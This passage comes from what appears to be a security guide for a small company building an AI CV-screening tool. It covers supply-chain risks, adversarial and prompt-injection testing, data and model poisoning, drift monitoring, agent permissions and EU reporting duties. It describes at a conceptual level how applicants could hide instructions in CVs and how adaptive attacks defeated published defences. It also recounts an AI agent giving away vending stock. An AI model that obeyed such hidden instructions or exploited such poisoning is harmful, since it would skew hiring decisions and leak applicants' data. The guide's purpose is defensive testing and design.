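The simplest precautions work best here. Waiting a week before installing an update helps because other people usually discover any malware first, though it would help less if everyone waited. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to install urgent ones sooner.

Installing less software also helps. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, a Python package for using the French developer Mistral's models. LiteLLM also connects to those models, but the attack didn't affect it because it sends requests directly over the web instead of using the package (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

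### Services that anyone can reach

Attackers don't need stolen credentials if a service doesn't require a login. Ray is an open-source system that spreads machine learning work across many computers. Its developers intended it for private, trusted networks, so by default it let anyone who could connect submit jobs without a password. Some users connected it to the internet anyway. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes how attackers used this weakness to take over the computers in a campaign called ShadowRay, which began in September 2023.

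Ray's developers disputed that this was a vulnerability, because the software worked as designed. The problem was easy to miss because many security scanners check for recognised flaws, and this was a deployment mistake. Anyone who can run jobs on a company's training machines can run up a large computing bill, and can probably also read the training data and replace the weights.

Companies still make similar mistakes. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations exposed to the internet, 9.6% of which accepted a default master key or required no login. The share among all LiteLLM installations is probably lower, because the scan covered only exposed ones. The research comes from Wiz, which sells cloud security. Shriki also reports flaws that let a logged-in attacker run code with full control of the machine, so a default key could lead to the theft of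 a company's cloud credentials.

The screening company should put its training machines on a private network and still require a login, so that one mistake doesn't expose everything. Developers of the most capable models need much stronger protection for their weights, because governments may try to steal them.

### Bringing in the model and the applications

At the screening company, the machine learning engineer would first choose a base model in safetensors format that needs no custom code. The engineer should type the developer's name carefully, since attackers publish models and packages under names that differ from popular ones by a letter. The engineer should also request an exact revision of the model. OpenSSF warns that code that always fetches the latest revision will fetch whatever an attacker uploads after taking over the developer's account.

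If the developer signs its models, the engineer verifies the signature. Otherwise, the company has to decide whether to trust an unsigned download. It can compare the files' hashes with any that the developer has published on a separate website, since an attacker who controlled only the repository account couldn't change those. If the developer hasn't published any, the company can record the hashes when it downloads the files. Checking the files against these hashes later will reveal any changes since the download, but not earlier tampering.

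The engineer should load the files for the first time on a machine with no access to the internet, the application archive or the company's passwords. If the files pass, the engineer copies them to the company's own storage, and every training run starts from that copy. The company then no longer depends on the public repository, and a later attack on the developer's account won't affect it.

The data engineer then prepares the applications. A program keeps only the text that a human reader would see, so that white-on-white instructions don't end up in the training set. The data engineer removes duplicates, looks at a sample of the outliers before deleting any, and compares each recruiter's invitation rates for different groups of applicants with those of other recruiters at the same employer. A recruiter who rejects every graduate of one college would stand out in that comparison, but one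 who rejects only a few more than colleagues do probably wouldn't. The data engineer gives the finished set a version number and a hash. Later batches go through the same process, and the company makes further checks before it retrains a live model.

The company pins every software library used in the training run by version and hash. The training account keeps its narrow permissions under AC-6, and its credentials expire when the run ends. The pipeline records the hashes of the inputs and signs the new model. The scoring service loads only models with that signature, so an insider who copies a different file onto the server will cause an outage instead of silently changing applicants' scores.

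A team of twelve could set most of this up in a few weeks, and much of the software is free. Sustaining the effort is harder: LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule because it was releasing versions more often, and the screening company will face the same pressure. The security lead should write down the reason whenever they let a release bypass a failed check.

If the developer trained the base model on poisoned text, the backdoor will pass through this process with valid hashes and a valid signature. Engineers can look for it only by testing how the model behaves.

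## Testing a model against attack before release

To find out how a finished model reacts to hostile input, someone has to attack it. At the screening company, staff or hired testers would try to cheat the tool before applicants do. They would describe the attacker they have in mind, choose attacks that person could carry out, run them, and compare the results with a pass mark the company had already set.

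The tests should cover the whole tool, including the filters and hidden instructions around the model. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Article 15 of the AI Act concerns how a deployed system behaves when someone tries to interfere with it. Attacking the model on its own is also worthwhile, because it shows how much protection would remain if an applicant got past the filters.

### Describing the attacker

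The attacker's goal has to be precise enough for two testers to agree on whether an attempt succeeded. Instead of the vague "fool the model", the goal could be to raise a mediocre CV's score above the interview threshold, say 70 out of 100, without adding a false claim. The ban on false claims matters because an invented degree would also raise the score, but a human reader would believe it too.

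Testers then decide what to assume the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) considers a white-box attacker, one who sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs, and one who sees only the final output. ETSI's report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* also sorts testing techniques by the knowledge they require. Most applicants learn only whether they got an interview. But the company's base model came from a public repository, so anyone who guesses which one it is can download the same weights and practise attacks on them. The company should therefore give its testers at least the base model's weights.

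An attacker's budget covers queries, working hours and computing power. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large budget because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call it secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day. A company selling a CV screener is more concerned with the attackers it is likely to face. No applicant will rent a cluster to get one interview, but a coaching firm with hundreds of clients might, since a trick that works for one client would work for all of them. The company could reasonably run its tests twice, once with an applicant's budget and once with a coaching firm's.

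### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test cases that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter them. Let *f* be the screening tool, *xᵢ* one of *n* test applications, *yᵢ* the correct decision on it (interview or no interview), and Δ the set of changes that the attacker may make, including no change at all. Then

robust accuracy = (1/*n*) Σ min over *δ* in Δ of 1[*f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*) = *yᵢ*]

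where the bracket equals 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it isn't. An application counts only if the tool decides correctly under every permitted change. Testers can't try every change, so the figure they measure is an upper limit. A better attacker might find a change that they missed.

*Attack success rate* looks at the same events from the attacker's side:

attack success rate = (correct decisions that the attack turns wrong) / (correct decisions before the attack)

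Suppose the tool decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, and an attack makes it decide 180 of those 900 wrongly. The attack success rate is 180/900, or 20%, and robust accuracy is 720/1,000, or 72%. With these definitions, robust accuracy always equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For prompt injection, testers often calculate the success rate by dividing successful attempts by total attempts.

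These figures can easily make a tool look more robust than it is. Suppose the tool makes no errors on unaltered CVs, and testers try three attacks that each defeat it on 20% of CVs, with no overlap between them. Average robust accuracy is 80%. But an attacker who can pick the right attack for each CV defeats the tool on 60% of them, so worst-case robust accuracy is only 40%. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness among leading image classifiers. The worst case is the more useful figure because attackers can choose the attack most likely to work.

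The size of the drop can mislead as well. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 58% under attack loses less than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but few employers would prefer it. A test report should therefore give accuracy both before and after the attack.

### Setting the pass mark first

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft international standard on statistical testing, requires organisations to choose the pass threshold before the assessment. Otherwise, a company that sees a 4% attack success rate two days before a release will be tempted to decide that 5% is acceptable. Organisations must base the threshold on the task, the context of use and current good practice, and document their reasons. The threshold may be a maximum drop in performance, a maximum share of failed test cases, or a maximum probability that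 the model breaks a stated rule.

The draft contains no recommended values and has only two sentences on how to measure adversarial robustness. Testers set the largest change that an attacker may make to an input, then count how often the model makes mistakes. This works well for images, because a program can measure how much each pixel has changed, but badly for CVs, because inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The screening company would do better to define the allowed change by meaning and permit any edit that leaves every claim in the CV true. A person then has to check at least a sample of the altered CVs, which makes the test slower and more expensive.

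### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose the testers make 300 independent attempts at prompt injection, and all of them fail. The company may want to report a success rate of zero. But if each attempt had a true probability *p* of success, all 300 would fail with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest *p* that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

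A tool that fails about once in 100 attempts would therefore pass such a test one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts in a test gives the approximate failure rate at which a tool would pass that often.

A 1% success rate sounds low, but it applies to a single attempt. For an attacker with 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. To be 95% confident that such an attacker would succeed less than 5% of the time, the company would need about 5,800 attempts without a single success. It could also reduce the number of tries. An attacker limited to ten would succeed about 10% of the time at the same 1% rate, which makes a cap on trial accounts a surprisingly effective control.

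The 1% is the highest rate the test can't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower. If the testers succeed at all, the limit rises. Three successes in 300 attempts is an observed rate of 1%, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%.

### Why the attempts are not independent

The arithmetic is valid only if the attempts are independent and real attackers behave like the testers. Both assumptions are doubtful. Testers tend to produce variations on a few ideas. If the 300 attempts consist of ten ideas with 30 rewordings each, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has in effect made ten attempts. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be about 26%.

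Attackers also learn from their failures. If an applicant with a trial account sees that one hidden instruction had no effect but another moved the score by two points, they will base the next try on the second. The chance of success then rises with each try, so the 63% figure is too low. One success can also lead to others, because anyone who finds a line that works can post it on a forum, where every reader can use it until the company notices.

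Dependence between attempts sometimes helps the defender. If everyone copies the same trick from the same website and the filter blocks it, the hundredth attempt will fail just as the first did. The 63% figure is therefore a poor forecast of what any particular attacker will achieve, and is useful mainly as a warning against reading too much into a clean test result.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

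Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences for language models to see what a persistent attacker can do. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the developer's restrictions. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences.

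The researchers adapted known attack methods, including automated search and reinforcement learning, to each defence. Each method proposes attacks, scores them, keeps the promising ones and revises them. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared the human attackers with a fixed list of attacks, the humans succeeded every time and the list never did.

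The screening company might well try two of the defences. They make the model's intended task more prominent, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted document. The attack success rate was as low as 1% when the attacks were ready-made ones from a benchmark, but an automated search that adapted to the defence raised it above 95% in both cases.

The attackers in these experiments had far more time and computing power than a typical applicant, so the results don't mean that nine in ten cheating applicants would succeed. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, and on different benchmarks, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. But they do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a list of old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will stop a skilled opponent.

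Tests of image classifiers have overstated robustness because the attacks were too weak or were calculated incorrectly. According to Talluri's synthesis of nine sources, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than in earlier tests in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. One frequent cause was *gradient masking*, in which a defence disrupts the calculation many attacks use to find the most damaging small change, but doesn't remove the weakness. The attack then fails, and the tester wrongly concludes that the model is robust. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues found a similar error in tests of defences that "purify" images before classifying them. These defences failed once the attackers did the calculation correctly.

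A program that is cheap to run usually finds better attacks on image models than any person can. But Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that automated attacks on language models were still slow and expensive, and that expert humans routinely beat them. Automated attackers have probably improved since then. A company that can afford only one kind of attacker should still start with a capable person, explain exactly how the filters work, and let them revise their attempts for several days.

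An adaptive test also needs a different pass mark. The company can measure how long skilled testers need to find an attack that works, since requiring zero successful attacks is unrealistic given Vassilev's proof that some prompt will always get through a finite set of guardrails. If the testers need only an afternoon, the coaching firm will too, but if they need three weeks, many attackers will give up or look for an easier target.

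### A test plan for the screening company

The plan below turns these points into tests a small company could run. The numbers are invented, and another company could justify different ones.

| Attack | What the testers do | Access and budget | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Reword 300 mediocre CVs without adding false claims | See the scores; 1,000 queries per CV | Robust accuracy of at least 75% |
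| Prompt injection, broad test | Hide instructions in CVs, using as many different ideas as possible | See the scores; 300 attempts | No successes |
| Prompt injection, adaptive test | Revise hidden instructions until one works | Know all the filters and the base model; two people for three weeks | First success takes at least ten working days |
| Data poisoning | Plant an odd phrase in 250 strong applications, retrain a copy of the model, then add the phrase to weak CVs | Control those applications but not their labels | The phrase adds less than two points on average |
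| Model poisoning | Search the downloaded model for phrases that raise almost any score | Have the weights; one week | No unexplained phrase adds more than five points |
| Confidentiality attack | Guess which of 1,000 applications were in the training data, when half of them were | See the scores | No more than 55% correct |

The broad test for prompt injection would catch a filter that misses common tricks, and its result comes with a confidence limit. The adaptive test shows how much work a determined attacker would need to do, but it gives no reliable estimate of a probability because two people working for three weeks produce a single observation.

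The poisoning test uses a fixed number of applications instead of a percentage because Souly and colleagues found that the number matters far more than the share. Each attempt requires the company to retrain a model, so it might manage only five attempts, compared with 300 in the prompt injection test. More money would only partly fix this. Even if all five results were clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 45%. The company should therefore use this test to find problems and rely on its checks of each new batch for protection.

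The ISO/IEC draft advises organisations to keep test data independent of the training data as far as practical, so the screening company should run all its tests on CVs that are new to the model. The draft also requires organisations to test disturbances both separately and in meaningful combinations. A reworded CV that also contains a hidden instruction might succeed where either trick alone would fail. For models that keep learning, the draft requires an assessment on both the old and the new data. After each retraining, the company would rerun the tests on last year's CVs as well as this year's, in case the model now resisted a new trick but no longer resisted an old one.

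### When defences interfere with one another

A company whose model fails one of these tests will add a defence, which may weaken an existing one. Researchers usually design a defence against a single risk and test it alone. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that runs defences in combination and measures the effect on each.

Sharma and colleagues began with 35 defences from the research literature. To enter the framework, a defence had to run, reproduce its published result and pass its output to the next step in a pipeline. They brought in 11, then tested about 700 combinations. They scored each defence by a measure suited to its purpose, such as robust accuracy for evasion, attack success rate for poisoning, and the share of each group that receives a favourable decision for fairness.

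Whether defences interfered with each other depended partly on the stage at which each one acted and on their order within a stage. Earlier studies had looked mainly at pairs of defences and had not examined these factors. For example, some developers protect a model from theft with a watermark, a hidden trigger that makes any copy respond in a recognisable way. This is technically very close to a backdoor, so a tool that removes backdoors might remove the watermark too. A watermark added after the tool has run would survive.

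The screening company should test the final combination of defences in the order in which they will run, and repeat every test after adding a defence. If it trains the model on reworded CVs to resist evasion, it should check again whether an outsider can tell whose application was in the training data. Sharma and colleagues assume that combining defences creates no new kind of attack, so their framework would miss a weakness that exists only in the combination, though human testers who attack the finished tool might find it.

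Specialists at a university could reuse only 11 of 35 published defences, so a company with twelve employees shouldn't plan its security around research code it hasn't run.

### What the European draft requires

Clause 11 of prEN 18282, the draft standard for Article 15(5), sets requirements for verification and testing. Only the table of contents for that clause is public. DIN sells the full English text of CEN-CENELEC's draft from €149.80. The headings cover:

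- general requirements, and the events in a system's lifecycle that trigger a test (11.1 and 11.2);
- the types of security test (11.3);
- tests of resistance to poisoning (11.4);
- adversarial tests, with separate headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge (11.5);
- tests for confidentiality attacks, and for exploitation of the model or algorithm (11.6 and 11.7);
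- composite and red-team tests (11.8);
- acceptance criteria (11.9).

A company that follows the plan above would have material for almost every heading. The attacker's budget has no separate heading, though the requirements on test design may cover it. If they don't, a provider could satisfy the clause with testers who stop after an hour.

The acceptance criteria matter most for Article 15, but they share a single page with the composite tests and the start of clause 12. That page has room for a rule on how to set a threshold, but hardly for a list of thresholds for different kinds of system. CEN-CENELEC also state in the draft's introduction that the measures do not guarantee protection against every possible attack, and that providers should reduce risks proportionately and on the basis of evidence. Providers should therefore expect to choose and justify their own thresholds.

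A separate European standard, prEN 18229-2, will cover accuracy and robustness more generally. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists its draft for January 2027, which leaves less than a year to finish it before the Act's requirements apply to hiring tools.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte et al. connect the Act's term "robustness" with accidental disturbances and "cybersecurity" with deliberate attacks. On that reading, "as resilient as possible" applies to a badly scanned CV, and "appropriate" to a CV with a hidden instruction. This is odd if attacks are the greater danger, because "as resilient as possible" sounds stricter.

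Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" would also have no end point, since another round of training might always help a little. *Appropriate* suggests a balance. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the word to the EU principle of proportionality and to the safety regulation rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the harm it would prevent. The screening company can use this rule to argue for a stopping point, but it still has to put a value on an interview that went to the wrong person.

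Nolte et al. add that a provider's choice of metric can make a system look more robust than it is, as average robust accuracy did in the example of the three attacks. Besides harmonised standards and measurement methods, they look to guidelines from the Commission and to the benchmarks that Article 15(2) requires it to encourage. Few reliable benchmarks exist yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same shortage and explains that rigorous tests against unforeseen attacks are difficult and slow, so researchers often skimp on them.

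Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a more basic problem than missing benchmarks is that robustness has meaning only once a provider has specified which part of the system's performance should stay stable, and against which disturbances. Those choices depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

Two medical systems look nearly identical because both use the same broad type of neural network to find disease in images, but researchers tested them differently. In the kidney cancer study, they tested the system with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, they trained the system on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones, without any adversarial attacks. Each test suited its system's likely problems, and neither would have been much use to the other team.

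For the screening tool, the company could likewise require the interview decision, the exact score, or the ranking of candidates to stay stable. A ranking can change even when scores move by only a point, so a tool might pass a test of its interview decisions but fail a test of its rankings.

For this reason, Tamponi and colleagues doubt that standards for all AI systems will be specific enough. They propose keeping such standards for shared principles and terms, and adding standards for each field that name the likely disturbances and suitable tests. They also want the European standards organisations to maintain a repository of good practice, to which providers could contribute new methods and experience. The aim is to leave providers less room for arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. The Commission's request to the standards organisations lends some support to the proposal, as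 it asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on when to use each.

A standard for hiring tools would help the screening company more than any general text, but it may take a long time to arrive. The Commission originally wanted the general standards by the end of April 2025, and prEN 18282 is now due in January 2027. A limited pool of experts would then have to write the standards for each field. The repository could start sooner, but providers have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to review the contributions.

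### Why not simply set a number?

A lawmaker might propose a fixed limit, such as an attack success rate of no more than 5% for any high-risk system. Small companies would know when they had done enough, and employers could compare products. Regulators already set numerical limits for lifts and brakes.

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the system, and attackers can study a standard and adapt to it. The defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues would easily have met a 5% limit on their inventors' published figures, but most would have failed it badly a few months later with no change to the defences. Specifying a standard set of attacks doesn't solve this for long. Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

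Providers could also game a fixed test. If developers know the official attacks, they can train a model to resist those specifically, which will improve its score much more than its security. This can happen without bad faith, because an engineer whose bonus depends on passing will naturally work on whatever the test contains.

These objections are strong against a number written into the Act, which took the EU years to negotiate, but weaker against one in a document that experts revise every few months, particularly if part of the test stays secret. They also don't justify letting the provider design the whole test. A company that chooses its own attackers, metric and threshold can game the test simply by choosing weak attackers and a lenient metric and threshold.

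A better compromise is for a standard to fix the test conditions and let the provider set the pass mark. The standard could require testers to know the defences, adapt their attacks to them and have a stated minimum time. It could also require providers to set the pass mark before testing starts and report the worst case. These rules would not go out of date when someone invents a new attack, because testers would be expected to use it. Employers could then compare a tool that resisted skilled testers for ten days with one that resisted them for two, even if both providers called their result appropriate.

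The screening company can work this way without waiting for a standard. For each test, it would record the threshold and the reasons for it, the version of the tool, what the testers knew, how long they had, and every attack that succeeded, even if the company later fixed the flaw. An outside auditor could check the record, and after release the company could compare it with the attacks that monitoring detects. If the adaptive testers found a working instruction on day four, the company would have to delay the release because the pass mark is ten days.

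## Running a deployed system and handling incidents

Tests before release cover only the attacks the testers thought of. Once the screening tool is on sale, applicants will invent others, and the model will change each time the company retrains it. The company therefore needs controls that work while the tool is running, and a plan for whom to tell when one fails.

### From login to score

The first step is to control access. Each employer gets its own account, with a daily limit on how many CVs it can score. One person could get around this limit by opening several trial accounts, so the company should check which business is behind each account and count all of that business's queries together.

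For every application, the company should log the account, the time, the score, and the versions of the model, hidden instructions and filters that produced it. Without the version numbers, a company that discovers a poisoned model can't work out which applicants that model scored. From December 2027 the AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers to keep those logs for at least six months. The log can refer to each CV by number, which keeps personal data out of a file that many engineers can read.

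Input checks remove invisible text and flag anything that looks like an instruction. Output checks are simple here, because a valid output is a whole number from 0 to 100. If the model returns anything else, such as its hidden instructions, the program discards it and sends the application to a recruiter. An undeserved score of 95 would still pass this check. To catch some undeserved scores, the company could score each CV with a simple program that counts qualifications and years of experience, and have a recruiter read any CV whose two scores differ by more than 25 points.

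### Drift and its causes

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), compares the share of cases in each band now, *pᵢ*, with the share in a reference period, *qᵢ*:

PSI = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, a value under 0.1 means little change and a value over 0.25 means a lot.

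Suppose that applicants need a score of at least 70 to get an interview. Normally, 50% score below 50, 30% score from 50 to 69, and 20% score 70 or more. One month, the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI) is only about 0.06, although the share of applicants who get an interview has risen by half.

A large employer nearby may have laid off some excellent engineers, or the coaching firm may have sold its phrase to 250 weak candidates out of 2,500. Both events produce the same three percentages, so no PSI threshold can distinguish them. If the firm sold the phrase to only 25 candidates, the PSI would be about 0.0007, well within ordinary monthly variation.

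To find the cause, the engineers can score the same 200 test CVs every night. The model's weights shouldn't change between retrainings, so if those scores move, someone has replaced the model or altered its instructions or filters. If the scores stay the same, the applicants have changed. The engineers can then rescore some high-scoring CVs with one sentence deleted at a time. Applicants who are laid-off engineers will keep most of their points, while the coaching firm's clients will lose theirs when the phrase is deleted.

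Even this doesn't prove an attack, because hundreds of applicants may have copied the phrase from a popular CV template. Someone has to find out where the phrase came from and who benefits.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale according to a written plan. The amended Article 72 (EUR-Lex) requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027, three months before the requirements for hiring tools begin. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, an assumption that may work for conventional AI but not for agents. That assumption is also doubtful for a tool that learns from every round of hiring.

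### When hiring outcomes train the next model

Once the coaching firm's strong clients have trained the model to favour their phrase, weak candidates who use it look better to recruiters. Recruiters invite some of them, and those invitations become training labels that strengthen the model's preference for the phrase.

A simple model shows how this builds up. Let *bₜ* be the number of points that the phrase adds after retraining *t*. In each round the firm's strong clients contribute *a* points, and a share *k* of the existing advantage carries over because recruiters trust the scores:

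*bₜ₊₁* = *a* + *k* *bₜ*

With invented values of *a* = 6 and *k* = 0.8, the phrase is worth 6 points after the first retraining, then 10.8, 14.6 and 17.7, and it levels off at *a*/(1 − *k*) = 30. If the company compares each new model only with the previous one and blocks jumps of more than ten points, it will approve every model in this series, even though the total increase exceeds ten points. It should also compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the first version it released.

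If the firm stops sending strong clients, the phrase loses only a fifth of its value per round and takes about three rounds to halve. The company can speed up this decline by weakening the loop. Recruiters could judge a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, and the engineers could give those decisions extra weight in training. If that reduced *k* to 0.5, the phrase would never be worth more than 12 points.

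A *retraining gate* is a set of checks that a new model must pass before it replaces the live one. The screening company's gate could require that:

- no recruiter or employer supplied more than a set share of the new labels;
- scores on the fixed test CVs stay close to those from both the previous model and the reference model;
- phrases common among newly invited applicants add less than two points to weak CVs;
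- the model still passes the attack tests it passed before release;
- a version trained without the newest batch gives similar scores;
- the new model scores live applications for a week, without recruiters seeing the results, and produces no surprises.

Legitimate changes will sometimes fail these checks. If employers start asking for a programming language that didn't exist when the reference model was trained, CVs that mention it should score higher. A failed check should therefore put the model on hold until the security lead has reviewed the failure, rather than reject the model automatically.

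Rollback means returning to an earlier model. The company has to store that model with the settings and vocabulary files it needs, and practise the switch before an emergency. It also has to know how far back to go. If the phrase entered the data in October and the company notices it in March, the last few models may all be poisoned. An older model may also lack recent protections, so the current filters should stay in place if they work with it. Rollback corrects only future scores, so the company must use its logs to find earlier applicants and score them again.

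### Prompt injection in a tool that acts

If the company now lets the tool email candidates and book interviews, a hidden line in a CV might make the tool send other people's applications to a stranger.

The input filter can't reliably prevent this. An attacker can disguise an instruction as a sentence from a reference letter, write it in Welsh, or split it between two parts of a CV. If the filter is itself a language model, the hidden instruction can target the filter too. The underlying problem is that a language model receives the company's instructions and the applicant's text as one sequence. Developers train models to prioritize the company's instructions, but an unusual enough input can override this training.

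Take the earlier assumption that 50 applicants a year hide an instruction. If the filter stops 90% of them and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

A filter that stops 99% of attacks still leaves about a 39% chance that at least one succeeds over repeated attempts. The company might accept that risk for a wrong score but not for a leak of its archive.

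NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that guardrails on the model cannot yet fully handle the security problems of agents on their own. The remedy is to restrict what a deceived agent can do. For example, the screening tool might be able to send one fixed invitation, to the address on the application, for a vacancy that is still open. It couldn't write its own emails or open other people's applications. Ordinary code would enforce these limits, so nothing in a CV could change them.

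Anthropic's experiments with a vending machine show why such limits help even without a hidden instruction. *Regulating AI Agents* recounts that the company's model Claude lost more than $1,000 running a machine at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. A rule in the payment software against giving away stock would have prevented the giveaway, regardless of what anyone had told the model.

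The company should also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that can take actions, and OWASP gives similar advice. One model reads the CV but has no tools and can only fill in a form with a score, years of experience and qualifications chosen from a list. A separate program reads the form and books the interview without seeing the CV. A hidden line in the CV could still inflate the score, but the form has no field for an instruction to email the archive. Adding a field for free-text comments would let such instructions through if a second language model read them.

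Fisher and Galluzzo caution against relying too heavily on recruiters' approval of each action as a safeguard. Attackers already flood people's phones with login requests until someone taps "approve", and an agent that asks too often trains its users to approve requests without checking them. The company would do better to reserve approvals for unusual cases, such as an invitation to someone whose two scores disagree.

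### Giving each agent its own identity

Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. They say it is already common for agents to share people's credentials. For example, the quickest way to let an agent book interviews is to give it a recruiter's password, but the calendar will then log the agent's bookings as the recruiter's, and the agent will be able to do everything the recruiter can.

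They also warn against long-lived API keys, because anyone who obtains such a key can use it. Most of the standards needed to replace them exist. OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives running software an identity that other services can check. At the screening company, a booking could work like this:

1. A recruiter logs in and authorises the agent to book interviews for one vacancy.
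2. An identity service gives the agent a token that names both the agent and the recruiter. The token works only with the calendar, only for that vacancy, and only for 15 minutes.
3. The calendar service checks the token and records both names with the booking.
4. The token expires, and the agent has to request another for its next task.

A further standard, DPoP, ties a token to a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

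A narrow token that expired within minutes would have been much less use to LiteLLM's October attacker than the owner's token was.

A valid identity doesn't show whose instructions an agent is following. An agent deceived by instructions in a CV still presents a valid token, so the calendar will accept it. The narrow permissions limit the damage and the log helps the company trace it, but neither prevents the deception.

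NIST's work on the subject is at an early stage. In the February 2026 concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began with basic questions, including what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last for one task or permanently, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would also examine logs that trace each action to an agent and then to the person who delegated the authority.

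The centre has since published a summary of the comments it received and is still accepting more on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). NIST has also continued the blog series with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The screening company can adopt the existing standards now, but it has no finished NIST guide to follow.

### Reporting a flaw in a model

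A researcher who finds a bug in ordinary software usually tells the vendor privately. The vendor writes a patch, and the flaw gets a public number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, with a list of affected versions. This process works for much of the screening company's software. When PyTorch's restricted loading mode turned out to be unsafe before version 2.6, an engineer only had to check the version and update.

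Patching works less well for a model's weights than for ordinary software. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) explains that there is often no patch, and that retraining can cost too much. It cites a competition to protect image classifiers in which the winning entry cut accuracy from 79% to 62%, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI found a bug that affected GPT-3 but decided that fixing it wasn't worth the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining.

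Version numbers are also less useful. Thousands of companies may fine-tune the same base model, and a trigger that works on the original may work on some of their versions but not others. The screening company can't tell from a list whether its own model is affected, so it has to try the attack. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want researchers to include a working example in their reports, and to inform the organisations that use a model as well as its vendor.

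The argument that publishing working attacks on machine learning is fairly safe has weakened since 2022. It relied on attacks being unreliable outside the laboratory. Many altered images still are, but anyone can paste a successful prompt injection into a CV. A researcher who finds such an injection should probably give the vendor and its customers time to respond before publishing the exact wording.

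A useful report on the screening tool would identify the exact model, instructions and filters, the input used, the access the attack required and how often it worked. Engineers learn much more from "succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts" than from "vulnerable". If the weakness came with the base model, the company should pass the report to that model's developer. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and similar databases collect cases in which AI has caused harm. They help researchers see patterns, but they don't identify which of a company's models has a flaw.

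### Two laws, two sets of deadlines

Companies must also report some incidents to the authorities. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the screening company only if it sells a product like the plug-in, while Article 73 of the AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems.

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk system |
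| First report | Within 24 hours | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days at most; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Later reports | Full notification within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or within a month (incident) | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
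| Recipient | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one platform | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| Start for hiring tools | September 11, 2026 | In effect, December 2, 2027 |

The left column follows the European Union's page on the reporting duties. The duties cover products already on the market and continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Manufacturers must also warn affected users.

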